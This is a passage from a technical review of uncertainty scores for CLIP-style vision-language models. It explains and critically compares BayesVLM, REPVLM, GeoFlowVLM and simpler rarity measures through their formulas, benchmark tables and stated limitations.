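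The comparison also slightly favours EPIG, because the researchers tuned two of EPIG's settings on validation data from the target style, and random and entropy selection have no equivalent settings. In a separate demonstration on satellite images, BayesVLM with 200 examples chosen by EPIG made fewer errors than CLIP with examples chosen by entropy. Since the model and the selection rule both differed, this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better examples.

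Selecting better fine-tuning images than random choice would, on its own, be weak evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty. ProbVLM is mainly meant to measure ambiguity, yet Upadhyay and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning CLIP on flower images with high ProbVLM uncertainty than on random images.

### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

The covariance formula depends on an image only through its features φ, which come from an encoder with fixed weights, so two visibly different images with the same features always have the same uncertainty. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar image familiar features, BayesVLM assigns it a low variance. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the encoder turns an unusual drawing into (1, 0), the features of a photograph. The drawing's variance factor is then 0.1 rather than 1.25, and the user gets no warning that the encoder has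 misrepresented it.

Separately trained encoders might produce different features for such a drawing, and an ensemble could reveal those differences. Dropout inside the encoder might also change the features. The Gaussian over P can't capture either kind of variation, because it covers changes in how the model combines features but not errors in the features themselves. It also covers only weights near one trained solution, while another training run might end at a distant solution that fits equally well. Baumann and colleagues list the restriction to the projection layers as a limitation of their method.

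BayesVLM's results on two difficult versions of ImageNet fit this account. On ImageNet-Sketch, whose drawings probably have unusual features, plain CLIP's ECE was 16 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 13, and BayesVLM reduced it to 8. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that models often misclassify, for example because the object is small or off-centre, and many of their features may be familiar. BayesVLM classified only 26.7% of these correctly and reduced ECE from plain CLIP's 33 points to 23, while temperature scaling, which doesn't use the features, reduced it to 18.

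## Estimating ignorance from how unusual an embedding is

BayesVLM gives an image a high variance if its features are rare in the fitting data. A more direct approach is to leave the weights aside and measure rarity itself. Suppose a model knows least about the kinds of input it has rarely seen, and the embeddings of such inputs lie in sparsely populated parts of the sphere. A low density of embeddings around a new point is then a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Ju and colleagues build on this idea in REPVLM, which they presented at ICML 2026. Its score for an input x with embedding z is

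U(x) = −log p(z | c)

where p is a probability density over the sphere and c indicates whether the input is an image or a text. REPVLM learns the density from a proxy dataset and leaves the encoder frozen.

### From uncertain weights to sparse regions

Ju and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the total variance of an embedding over all plausible weights, and they connect it to density in three steps. Only the step from variance to sensitivity is a derivation. Near the trained weights θ*, they treat the encoder f as a linear function of its weights:

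f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

The Jacobian J(x) contains the rate at which each entry of the embedding changes with each weight. If Σ is the covariance of the weights under the posterior, then

U(x) ≈ Tr(J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ)

An embedding that moves a lot when the weights change slightly is therefore uncertain.

The next step is that sensitivity is low where training data are dense. To support it, Ju and colleagues use the condition that holds when training has converged and no small change in the weights would lower the average loss:

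∫ (∇ℓ)ᵀ J(x) p(x) dx = 0

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. This condition constrains only an average. Large contributions from different images can cancel, and J(x) can be large wherever ∇ℓ is close to zero. Ju and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that smooth encoders tend to be less sensitive in dense regions in practice, but they don't prove it.

Ju and colleagues explicitly assume that the density of embeddings reflects the density of inputs. But an encoder can stretch some regions and squeeze others. If it spreads one group of images over ten times the volume of an equally common group, the first group's embeddings are a tenth as dense. Ju and colleagues argue that contrastive training gathers similar inputs into tight clusters and pushes rare ones into sparse regions. However, it also pushes non-matching embeddings to spread evenly over the sphere,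 as Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. A perfectly even spread would give every embedding the same density, so the score can only separate rare inputs from common ones if training leaves the spread uneven.

The two-dimensional example of BayesVLM shows another gap in the argument. The photograph's and the drawing's feature vectors both have length one, so their embeddings are equally sensitive to the weights, yet the drawing's variance was 12.5 times as large. That difference comes entirely from Σ, so the size of J(x) can't explain it. The conclusion that rare inputs are uncertain may still be right, and BayesVLM's formula supports it more directly. But as Ju and colleagues say, the three steps are a motivation for the score rather than a proof, so the case for REPVLM depends mainly on its experiments.

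### Learning a density on the sphere

REPVLM estimates the density with flow matching. It trains a neural network to gradually move points that start out spread uniformly over the sphere until they are distributed like the embeddings.

For each training example, the program draws an embedding z₁ from the proxy dataset, a random point z₀ on the sphere and a time t between 0 and 1. It then finds the point that lies a fraction t of the way from z₀ to z₁ along a great circle, the shortest route on the surface:

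z_t = [sin((1 − t)θ) z₀ + sin(tθ) z₁] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between z₀ and z₁. A point that follows this route at constant speed has the velocity

u_t = (θ / sin θ) · [cos(tθ) z₁ − cos((1 − t)θ) z₀]

The network receives z_t, t and c, and learns to predict u_t by minimising the squared error. Many routes to different embeddings pass close to any given point, so the best prediction there is their average velocity. Moving points at this average velocity transforms the uniform distribution at t = 0 into the distribution of embeddings at t = 1.

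A straight line from z₀ to z₁ would be simpler than a great circle, but it leaves the sphere. If z₀ and z₁ are at right angles, the line's midpoint has length 0.71, while embeddings have length 1. On ImageNet, Ju and colleagues found that REPVLM's Acc@90% was 73.3% with great circles and 71.6% with straight lines.

To compute the density at a new embedding, the program follows the current backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 and adds up its divergence. The divergence is the rate at which neighbouring points move apart. Where it is positive the points thin out, and where it is negative they crowd together. If v is the learned velocity, then

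log p(z | c) = log p₀ − ∫₀¹ div v dt

where p₀ is the uniform density, one divided by the sphere's surface area. Since p₀ is the same everywhere, only the integral affects how inputs rank. If the integral is −5, for example, the density is e⁵, or about 148, times the uniform density.

REPVLM approximates the integral with five backward steps and returns to the sphere after each one. Computing the exact divergence in 512 dimensions would take hundreds of gradient calculations per step, so REPVLM estimates it as εᵀ(∂v/∂z)ε, using a single random direction ε tangent to the sphere. The average of this quantity over such directions equals the divergence. Five steps were enough on ImageNet, where Acc@90% was 69.4% with one step, 73.7% with five and 73.5% with eight. Ju and colleagues calculate that the five steps add only 0.55 billion operations to those of the encoder, and that REPVLM therefore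 needs slightly less computation than ProbVLM.

A network that fitted a finite proxy dataset perfectly would put all of the density on the exact proxy embeddings, which would make the score useless for new images. The main experiments used 500,000 pairs, and the training schedule implies that each pair was used about 1,600 times. REPVLM therefore relies on the network to smooth the density between the proxy embeddings, but the training objective doesn't determine how much smoothing is right.

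### Simpler measures of rarity

Ju and colleagues also turned four simpler quantities into confidence scores. The simplest is the embedding norm, which is the length of an embedding before normalisation. The cosine doesn't depend on this length, so one might expect it to be arbitrary. Draganov and colleagues explain why it isn't. The gradient of the cosine similarity between z and its partner is perpendicular to z and has size sin φ / ‖z‖, where φ is the angle between them. By Pythagoras, a training step with learning rate γ changes the length to

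‖z′‖² = ‖z‖² + γ² sin² φ / ‖z‖²

Each such step makes the embedding longer, so kinds of input that appear more often in training should end up with longer embeddings. Draganov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with classes of unequal size. They also trained image-only models on CIFAR-10 and found that CIFAR-100 images had shorter embeddings and that accuracy rose with embedding length.

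But they also found that human annotators agreed more on images with longer embeddings, so a short embedding can indicate an ambiguous image as well as an unfamiliar one. The explanation is also incomplete, because weight decay shrinks embeddings and all inputs share the same weights. For CLIP, *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) reports that the longest embeddings in COCO belong to unusual captions such as "I am not sure what this image is", the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Ju and colleagues' classification tests use only the norms of image embeddings.

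Levi and Gilboa proposed a score called conformity, the average cosine similarity between an embedding and all the others in a dataset. Conformity is almost perfectly correlated with the embedding's cosine similarity to the dataset's mean embedding (0.9998 on COCO), which is much faster to compute. Ranking images by their similarity to the mean gives the same order as ranking them by the density of a single von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the mean.

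Ju and colleagues treat closeness to the mean as a sign of confidence, whereas Levi and Gilboa treat it as a sign of uncertainty. Levi and Gilboa argue that common themes have more unlabelled matches, and that CLIP reduces its loss on them by placing them near the mean, where their cosines with other inputs differ less. The two readings are compatible if they refer to different kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary street scene can closely resemble the encoder's training images and still fit hundreds of captions. Someone who uses conformity to reject unfamiliar images may therefore keep the most ambiguous ones.

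The whitened-CLIP score is based on a Gaussian model of the unnormalised embeddings. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. The negative log density is then half the squared length of the whitened embedding, plus a constant. Whitening gives a lot of weight to directions in which embeddings vary little. A deviation of 2 along a direction with variance 4 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared length, while a deviation of 0.2 along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 4.

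Researchers disagree about whether the Gaussian assumption holds. Technion's *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) supports it theoretically and reports nearly Gaussian features in several pretrained models. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, reply that individual coordinates can look Gaussian when the whole vector is not. In their test of a large CLIP model on COCO images, the lengths of the whitened embeddings varied about six times as much as those of a matching Gaussian. They also prove that a loss based on cosines can't determine these lengths, because multiplying each embedding by its own positive factor leaves every cosine unchanged.

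This matters more for thresholds than for rankings. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that whitened length had a rank correlation of 0.80, averaged over six encoders, with distance to the nearest neighbours, a measure of rarity that doesn't assume any distribution. But a threshold that only 1% of images should exceed under the Gaussian assumption flagged 31% of them. Setting the threshold from the measured distribution of lengths fixes this and requires estimating only a one-dimensional distribution.

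The last of the four scores is based on a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the proxy embeddings in Euclidean space. The mixture can represent more than one cluster, but it doesn't account for the embeddings lying on a sphere.

### How well the scores find errors

Ju and colleagues compared the scores by selective classification. The table gives Acc@90% for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, using Conceptual Captions as the proxy dataset for methods that need one. ObjectNet contains images of objects in unusual poses and settings.

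| Test images | Dropout in the encoder | Embedding norm | Whitened CLIP | Conformity | Gaussian mixture | REPVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Food101 | 87.7% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 82.6% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 80.4% | 81.2% | 87.3% |
| ObjectNet | 54.3% | 67.6% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 58.5% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 82.0% | 75.5% | 79.2% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 88.5% |
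| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.4% | 66.4% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 46.9% | 65.6% |

REPVLM leads on four of the six benchmarks, with a wide margin on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet, ProbVLM reached only 66.1%. Across all three proxy datasets that Ju and colleagues tried, REPVLM has the highest Acc@90% in 10 of 18 comparisons. Its main strength is consistency, since the Spearman correlation between rejection and accuracy was at least 0.988 in all 18 cases. Each of the other scores had at least one much weaker correlation, such as 0.430 for the embedding norm on ImageNet-R.

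The embedding norm beats REPVLM by three percentage points on Food101, although the norm needs no proxy dataset and the encoder computes it anyway. The embedding norm and whitened CLIP also beat REPVLM on ImageNet-Sketch, whichever proxy dataset REPVLM uses. This matters for a measure of ignorance because drawings are a standard example of unfamiliar input. Conformity does best on the drawings in this table. However, Levi and Gilboa noticed that sketches with high conformity tend to be simple and clean, so high conformity may indicate that a drawing is easy to recognise, regardless of what the encoder has learned about drawings in general.

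Ju and colleagues think the results support their theory because the methods that estimate density more faithfully did better overall. But they infer each method's faithfulness from its design, and the embedding norm's success on Food101 doesn't fit the pattern because the norm is not a density estimate.

With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder and the same proxy dataset, most of REPVLM's advantage disappears. Its Acc@90% on ImageNet is 88.5%, compared with 87.7% for conformity. On five of the six benchmarks, it beats the best simple score by less than one point or ties with it. On the sixth, ImageNet-Sketch, REPVLM reaches 85.5% and the embedding norm 82.4%, whereas the norm was ahead with the smaller encoder. Whitened CLIP did badly with this encoder and ranked the drawings almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −0.964. For a large CLIP model, conformity or the embedding norm therefore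 gives most of the benefit without training another network.

### The proxy dataset defines what is unusual

The theory concerns the data that trained the encoder, but REPVLM measures density in a proxy dataset. If the proxy for a VLM trained on chest X-rays were ordinary web photographs, every X-ray would look unusual, including the kinds most common in its training data. Ju and colleagues reply that all post-hoc methods need a representative proxy dataset and that specialised models need one from their own field. ProbVLM and BayesVLM do need such a dataset, but the embedding norm and dropout in the encoder do not.

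The ViT-B/32 encoder in their experiments was trained on LAION-2B, one of the three proxy datasets. If the score measures what the encoder has seen, a sample of LAION should be the best proxy. The table gives REPVLM's Acc@90% with each proxy.

| Test images | Conceptual Captions | DataComp | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Food101 | 90.4% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
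| ObjectNet | 74.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.5% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% |

The density estimate did better with Conceptual Captions than with LAION on five of the six benchmarks, though the difference on ImageNet is within the variation between runs. Ju and colleagues attribute this to LAION being noisier, since a density estimate reproduces the noise in its proxy dataset. The results for conformity are consistent with this explanation. Conformity did better with LAION on five of the six benchmarks, perhaps because averaging half a million embeddings removes most of the noise that a flexible density would reproduce.

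Even so, this explanation is awkward for the theory. The encoder also learned from the noisy images, so a measure of its knowledge should count them as familiar. With a cleaner proxy dataset, the score measures distance from clean, well-composed photographs, which may predict errors better without being a better estimate of ignorance.

The size of the proxy dataset matters much less than its content. With Conceptual Captions, Acc@90% on ImageNet was 73.3% for 50,000 pairs and 73.8% for a million, although the Spearman correlation rose from 0.973 to 0.998.

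### Rare inputs can be well understood

Density also fails to measure ignorance when an input is rare but easy. An encoder may need only a few training examples to correctly place a photograph of an uncommon animal with a distinctive shape, but two common dishes that look alike may remain hard to tell apart after thousands of examples. The number of examples a model needs depends on how difficult the distinction is as well as on how often it comes up.

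Ju and colleagues list this among REPVLM's limitations and point out the risk for under-represented groups. One of their proposed uses is data curation, which means automatically removing the highest-scoring inputs from a web dataset before training the next model. If the dataset contains few photographs of people in a particular traditional dress, the filter would tend to remove them even if the encoder handles them well, and the next model would have even fewer to learn from. Ju and colleagues therefore recommend sending such inputs to human reviewers instead of deleting them automatically, and checking the score separately for each subgroup. Both measures would limit the harm, but they don't make the score better at separating rarity from ignorance.

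The highest-scoring inputs in the curation test included heavily blurred images and nonsensical captions. These may be good candidates for removal, but blur often makes an image ambiguous, so an unusual embedding can be a sign of aleatoric uncertainty too.

Ju and colleagues' experiments include no active-learning test like BayesVLM's, so they don't show whether training on inputs with high scores reduces errors.

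### Unfamiliar inputs in dense regions

Density estimates can also fail in the opposite direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) studied three families of models that learn the density of images, including flow-based ones, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* After training on CIFAR-10, which shows objects such as dogs and trucks, the models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. The same happened with several other pairs of datasets. Nalisnick and colleagues advised against using such densities to detect unfamiliar inputs until researchers understood this behaviour better.

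High density need not mean familiarity, partly because the densest region in a high-dimensional space can contain almost no samples. In a standard Gaussian with 768 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √768, or 27.7, from the centre. The density is e³⁸⁴ times higher at the centre than at that distance, but almost no samples fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. Levi and Gilboa found a similar shape in CLIP, where COCO image embeddings lie at roughly equal distances from their mean and none lie close to it. An unfamiliar image that landed near the mean could therefore get a high density even though no training images lie there.

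REPVLM is also a flow-based model, but it works on embeddings rather than pixels. Ju and colleagues attribute the failures of pixel models to low-level statistics, which CLIP's encoder should largely discard in favour of meaning. They tested REPVLM with ImageNet as the familiar data and two unfamiliar sets, the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and the satellite photographs of EuroSAT. REPVLM assigned lower densities to both unfamiliar sets than to ImageNet.

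Ahnouch and Elaachak got good results in a similar test with a much simpler score, whitened length. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. With a ViT-B/32 CLIP encoder, whitened length reached an average AUROC of 0.895 when COCO was the familiar dataset and 0.947 when CIFAR-100 was. The raw embedding norm had values of 0.159 and 0.769, respectively, so the direction of its relationship with familiarity depended on the dataset. This would make sense if the norm reflects what CLIP saw in training and not what the user treats as familiar.

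Working on embeddings doesn't always avoid the problem. Ju and colleagues repeated their classification tests with a SigLIP 2 model. REPVLM still did well on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with correlations of at least 0.998. On ImageNet, its correlation was −0.693 with Conceptual Captions as the proxy dataset, −0.290 with LAION and only 0.573 with DataComp. The negative correlations mean that, with the first two proxy datasets, rejecting the lowest-density images tended to lower accuracy.

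Ju and colleagues suggest that SigLIP 2's extra training objectives add information about texture to its embeddings, so that density no longer reflects meaning alone. They add that errors on ordinary photographs often come from confusing similar classes rather than from a lack of training data, so they limit their claims to CLIP-style models. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. On the same ImageNet images, the embedding norm had a correlation of 1.000 and an Acc@90% of 86.3%, compared with 78–79% for REPVLM, so SigLIP 2 does contain a usable signal about its errors. But the norm was also unreliable on this encoder, with a correlation of −0.588 on CIFAR-100.

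Even a perfect density estimate would miss the same kind of error that BayesVLM misses. If the encoder places the sketch of a cat among photographs of foxes, the sketch's embedding lies in a dense region and gets a low uncertainty score.

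## Estimating both kinds from a joint density of images and text

REPVLM learns separately how common each image embedding and each text embedding is. It doesn't learn which images go with which texts, even though every match a VLM makes pairs an image with a text. Nautiyal and colleagues therefore developed GeoFlowVLM, which learns a joint density of image and text embeddings and derives one score for ambiguity and another for ignorance from that density. GeoFlowVLM uses the same kind of flow matching as REPVLM, and the two papers share several authors. The results here come from the November 2026 version of the GeoFlowVLM paper.

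### Four densities from one network

Let x be an image embedding and y a text embedding. Their joint density factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The marginal densities p(x) and p(y) measure how common an image x and a text y are. The conditional density p(x | y) measures how likely the image is given the text, and p(y | x) measures how likely the text is given the image.

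GeoFlowVLM learns all four with one network. A mask gives each embedding in a pair one of three roles: generated, observed or absent. To learn p(x | y), the network generates the image embedding with the caption embedding observed. To learn p(x), it generates the image embedding with the caption embedding absent. At every training step, each pair gets one of the four masks at random. The absent role is necessary because p(x), the average of p(x | y) over all captions, has no exact formula, and a network trained only with real captions hasn't learned to generate image embeddings without one.

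Nautiyal and colleagues trained the model on 990,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions and used a consistency check to guide its design. On average, knowing the caption should raise the log density of the image by exactly as much as knowing the image raises the log density of the caption. This gain is the mutual information between images and texts, so it can't be negative. (The entropy split uses a different mutual information, between the answer and the model's weights.) An early version of the network failed the check, with gains of −24 nats for images and −488 nats for captions (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Doubling the number of weights didn't fix this.

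The researchers then split the network into two branches. One learns the marginals, and the other learns only the correction that turns a marginal into a conditional. The gains became 34.5 and 35.6 nats. A split network with no more weights than the early version also passed, so the split, rather than the extra size, solved the problem.

### A caption's ambiguity

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of an image and a text compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

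PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = log p(x | y) − log p(x)

GeoFlowVLM's aleatoric score for a caption is minus the average PMI over the images that go with it:

u_aleatoric(y) = −E[ log p(x | y) − log p(x) ], with x drawn from p(x | y)

The average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the score is at most 0, and equals 0 when the caption gives no information about the image.

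Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally likely images, and each caption fits some of them equally well and the rest not at all.

| Images that the caption fits | Probability of each given the caption | Probability of each without it | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 100 similar images | 0.01 | 0.001 | −2.30 |
| 50 cats and 50 dogs | 0.01 | 0.001 | −2.30 |
| All 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

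The two captions with 100 matches get the same score because the formula depends on how many images fit, not on how they are arranged. A distribution with a single centre would have to be much wider to cover the cats and dogs than to cover 100 similar images. The two groups can't be detected from the score alone, but the flow can also draw samples from p(x | y). For "a pet", a good model would return some cats and some dogs, and a search program could then ask the user which they meant.

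In this example, the score is the logarithm of the share of images that the caption fits, so it depends on the collection as well as the caption. If 10% of the images show dogs, "a dog" scores −2.30, and if 90% do, it scores −0.11. GeoFlowVLM uses its proxy dataset as the collection, so "a dog" may be much less helpful for searching a kennel's photographs than its score suggests.

To score a real caption, GeoFlowVLM draws eight image embeddings from p(x | y), evaluates both log densities at each and averages the differences. The score is a small difference between two large estimates. With CLIP's 1,024-dimensional embeddings, each log density is around 4,100 nats, while the average difference on new pairs from the training source is about 27. Taken literally, 27 nats would mean that a typical caption narrows the choice to one in 500 billion equally likely images. The score also varies with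 the network's design. After the same number of training steps, the smaller split network gave 61 nats on pairs where the larger one gave 34.5. The score is therefore better suited to ranking captions than to estimating how many images match each one.

### What CLIP's own similarity estimates

A perfectly trained CLIP model would already estimate PMI. *OODBench* (2026) derives this for a single image x with a list of candidate captions, where the true one comes from p(y | x) and the others come from p(y). By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate yᵢ is the true one is proportional to p(yᵢ | x) / p(yᵢ). CLIP's softmax makes it proportional to exp(t x·yᵢ). The loss is lowest when the two agree, which requires

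t x·y = PMI(x, y) + constant

With image-to-caption matching alone, the constant could differ between images. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) shows that for CLIP's symmetric loss, which also matches captions to images, PMI plus a single constant is optimal. SigLIP's loss leads to a similar result. In a batch of N pairs, each image has one true caption and N − 1 mismatched ones, so at the optimum t x·y + b equals PMI minus log(N − 1). For a batch of 32,768, −log(N − 1) is about −10.4, close to SigLIP's starting bias of −10.

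In the example with 1,000 images, the PMI between a caption and an image it fits is 6.91 if the caption fits only that image and 2.30 if it fits 100. With t = 100, an ideal CLIP model would give the specific caption a cosine 0.046 higher than the vague one. A vague caption's best cosine should therefore be lower, which may be why the plain cosine was competitive with GroVE on everyday photographs.

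A single cosine still can't measure ambiguity. A PMI of 2.30 can mean that a vague caption fits the image and 99 others, or that a specific caption fits the image poorly. GeoFlowVLM's score avoids this problem because it averages over images drawn from p(x | y), where poor fits are rare. CLIP's architecture also limits how closely its cosines can follow PMI. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* reports a proof about similarities computed from d-dimensional features, such as CLIP's.

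That proof shows that such similarities can't represent PMI exactly if the table of PMI values has a rank (number of linearly independent rows) above d + 1. The 2026 review presents the proof alongside other results on CLIP's optimum.

### Ranking retrieval errors

Nautiyal and colleagues tested the aleatoric score in 16 settings, combining four datasets, both retrieval directions and two encoders (a large CLIP model and a SigLIP model). They trained every method on the same Conceptual Captions pairs, without using the test datasets. This is a harder test than those in which AsymVLM and GroVE did best. The table gives Spearman correlations between uncertainty and Recall@1 for finding images from captions, where −1 is ideal. The AsymVLM column shows results for its von Mises–Fisher version.

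| Dataset and encoder | ProbVLM | AsymVLM | GeoFlowVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, CLIP | −0.971 | −0.961 | −0.939 |
| Flickr30k, SigLIP | −0.944 | −0.976 | −0.949 |
| COCO, CLIP | −0.981 | −1.000 | −0.978 |
| COCO, SigLIP | −0.707 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
| CUB-200, CLIP | −0.498 | −0.762 | −0.998 |
| CUB-200, SigLIP | −0.918 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Flowers-102, CLIP | −0.818 | 0.307 | −0.981 |
| Flowers-102, SigLIP | −0.947 | −0.947 | −0.990 |

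GeoFlowVLM is the only method whose correlation is negative in all 16 settings, but it is best in only nine, including one tie. The correlation is positive in two settings for ProbVLM and in one for each version of AsymVLM. GroVE does poorly throughout, with no correlation stronger than −0.552, which fits its earlier difficulty with datasets it wasn't trained on.

GeoFlowVLM's results are weaker for finding captions from images. On Flickr30k with CLIP, its correlation was −0.515, compared with −0.862 for ProbVLM. With SigLIP, it was −0.571, compared with −0.794 for AsymVLM. The model's densities are also least consistent on Flickr30k. With CLIP, the estimated mutual information was 15 nats from the image side and 7 from the text side, though the two should be equal. When finding captions from images, every method scores an image by the uncertainty of the caption it retrieves, so these correlations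 don't test any estimate of the image's own ambiguity.

GeoFlowVLM's largest gains are on birds and flowers, where a caption can fit images of several species. Nautiyal and colleagues suggest that its flexible conditional density helps there because the other methods use distributions with one peak, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AsymVLM, one of those methods, reached a correlation of −0.988 on the same bird captions and photographs with SigLIP. GeoFlowVLM has a clearer advantage in stability, since switching encoders changed its correlation by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.32 for ProbVLM and AsymVLM.

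In another experiment, the researchers examined the conditional density directly by drawing five image embeddings for each of several thousand COCO captions and matching each sample to the nearest of 5,000 test images. Among the 10% of captions with the lowest aleatoric scores, 70.3% had at least two samples that matched the same image. Among the 10% with the highest scores, 21.0% did, and the samples for a typical caption matched images of different bathrooms or different moments of a baseball game. CLIP's Recall@1 was 59.8% for the low-scoring captions and 30.0% for the high-scoring ones.

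The repeated matches mainly confirm that the score reflects the width of the learned density, as the formula implies. One of the five samples matched the caption's own image for 37.9% of the specific captions and 11.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with about 0.1% for random choice. This is better evidence, because it shows that the model has learned something about which images fit a caption.

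### Adding the predicted label to the epistemic score

For classification, REPVLM adds the rarity of the image to the rarity of the prompt for the predicted class. If ŷ is that prompt's embedding, its score is

u_REPVLM(x) = −log p(x) − log p(ŷ)

This treats the image and the prompt as independent. GeoFlowVLM replaces the prompt's marginal density with its density given the image:

u_epistemic(x) = −log p(x) − log p(ŷ | x)

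The sum is the negative log of the joint density, −log p(x, ŷ). With the same marginals, the two scores differ by exactly the PMI:

u_epistemic(x) = u_REPVLM(x) − PMI(x, ŷ)

A familiar image with a familiar prompt can therefore still get a high score if the two rarely occur together. Nautiyal and colleagues found such cases in ImageNet, including a hedge maze that CLIP labelled "bell cote". Sketches, embroideries and toys tended to get high scores from the image term instead.

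The prompt term also tends to be lower for class names that people use more often. Across 928 ImageNet classes, its average had a rank correlation of −0.588 with the number of training captions that contain the name. The correlation was only 0.173 for the image term, which doesn't use the prompt.

### Ranking classification errors

Nautiyal and colleagues used selective classification to compare the epistemic scores on five datasets with both encoders. GeoFlowVLM had a higher Acc@90% than REPVLM in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, but ProbVLM scored higher than both in three. The table shows six of the ten settings.

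| Test images and encoder | REPVLM | ProbVLM | GeoFlowVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 82.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% |
| ObjectNet, CLIP | 84.3% | 73.2% | 84.9% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP | 79.7% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Food-101, SigLIP | 96.0% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet-R, SigLIP | 97.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| ObjectNet, SigLIP | 80.7% | 67.3% | 82.6% |

The prompt term accounts for much of this. In one CLIP run on ImageNet, the image term alone reached 81.4%, compared with 83.6% for the full score and 82.2% for REPVLM.

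With SigLIP, the score is less reliable on ordinary photographs. GeoFlowVLM's correlation between rejection and accuracy, ideally 1, was 0.675 on ImageNet and 0.692 on Food-101. REPVLM's was negative on ImageNet and 0.755 on Food-101. ProbVLM did not have this weakness on either dataset. Nautiyal and colleagues suspect the cause is the image density, which GeoFlowVLM and REPVLM both use.

This result casts doubt on Ju and colleagues' earlier explanation that REPVLM failed with SigLIP 2 because of that model's extra training objectives. Nautiyal and colleagues used the original SigLIP, which was trained with only the sigmoid loss, and REPVLM's correlation on ImageNet was still negative.

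A more accurate density also didn't make unfamiliar images easier to detect. GeoFlowVLM assigned higher likelihoods than REPVLM to new image embeddings on every dataset tested. But its AUROC for distinguishing ImageNet photographs from Conceptual Captions images with CLIP was 0.704, compared with 0.722 for REPVLM. Whichever method was used, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images also flagged at least 75% of the familiar ones, except on CIFAR-100 with CLIP.

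The comparison leaves out scores that need no training, such as the embedding norm and conformity, which performed nearly as well as REPVLM with a large CLIP model. It also omits a baseline that subtracts t times the cosine from REPVLM's score. Since t times the cosine estimates PMI, this difference should approximate GeoFlowVLM's score with almost no extra computation. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain requires a joint density and how much comes from the match score that CLIP already provides.

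GeoFlowVLM is also slower than its competitors. With embeddings computed in advance, its aleatoric score takes 6.6 milliseconds per caption on one GPU, or nearly three minutes for COCO's 25,000 test captions. GroVE takes 2.2 milliseconds per caption, and ProbVLM and AsymVLM take less than 0.01. GeoFlowVLM's epistemic score takes 0.69 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.24 for REPVLM. Halving the number of samples and the network evaluations per integration, and using fewer random directions, cuts both of GeoFlowVLM's times to about a quarter. These changes hardly affected the rankings on the two datasets tested, though they make the individual density values less accurate.

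### How ambiguity can enter the epistemic score

GeoFlowVLM uses different formulas for its aleatoric and epistemic scores, but the epistemic score includes the density p(ŷ | x), which depends on how many captions suit the image. A density has to integrate to one, so it is spread more thinly when an image has many plausible captions.

GeoFlowVLM can give two equally familiar images different epistemic scores even if the model has learned both equally well. If one image has a single plausible caption and the other has 100 equally plausible ones, each occupying a separate region the same size as the first image's caption, the conditional density at any one of the 100 is a hundredth as high. This raises −log p(ŷ | x), and therefore the epistemic score, by 4.61. This part of the score is aleatoric by definition, because more training pairs wouldn't remove the difference; p(y | x) would converge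 to a distribution that really is spread over 100 captions.

The label "Walker hound", predicted for one of the images with a high prompt term, shows how this could happen. People who post a photograph of such a dog usually write "dog" or the animal's name, so the breed is an unlikely caption even when it is correct. CLIP may still have learned the breed well from its own, much larger training set. The prompt term could likewise raise the epistemic scores of the easily classified product photographs to which ProLIP gave wide distributions.

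The leak doesn't necessarily hurt selective classification. An image that shows both a cat and a dog is hard to label however much the model knows, so rejecting it can raise accuracy. The epistemic score can therefore have the higher Acc@90% even if it includes some aleatoric uncertainty. Sampling captions from p(y | x) and subtracting their average −log p(y | x) could correct the leak. In the example, this would cancel the 4.61, because the average rises by the same amount, but it would require the slow sampling that the aleatoric score uses.

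Epistemic uncertainty can also affect the aleatoric score. If a caption uses a technical term that is missing from the proxy dataset, training does not ensure that p(x | y) is narrow, even if the term refers to a very specific kind of image. A wide p(x | y) would make such a specific caption look vague only because the flow was not trained on the term.

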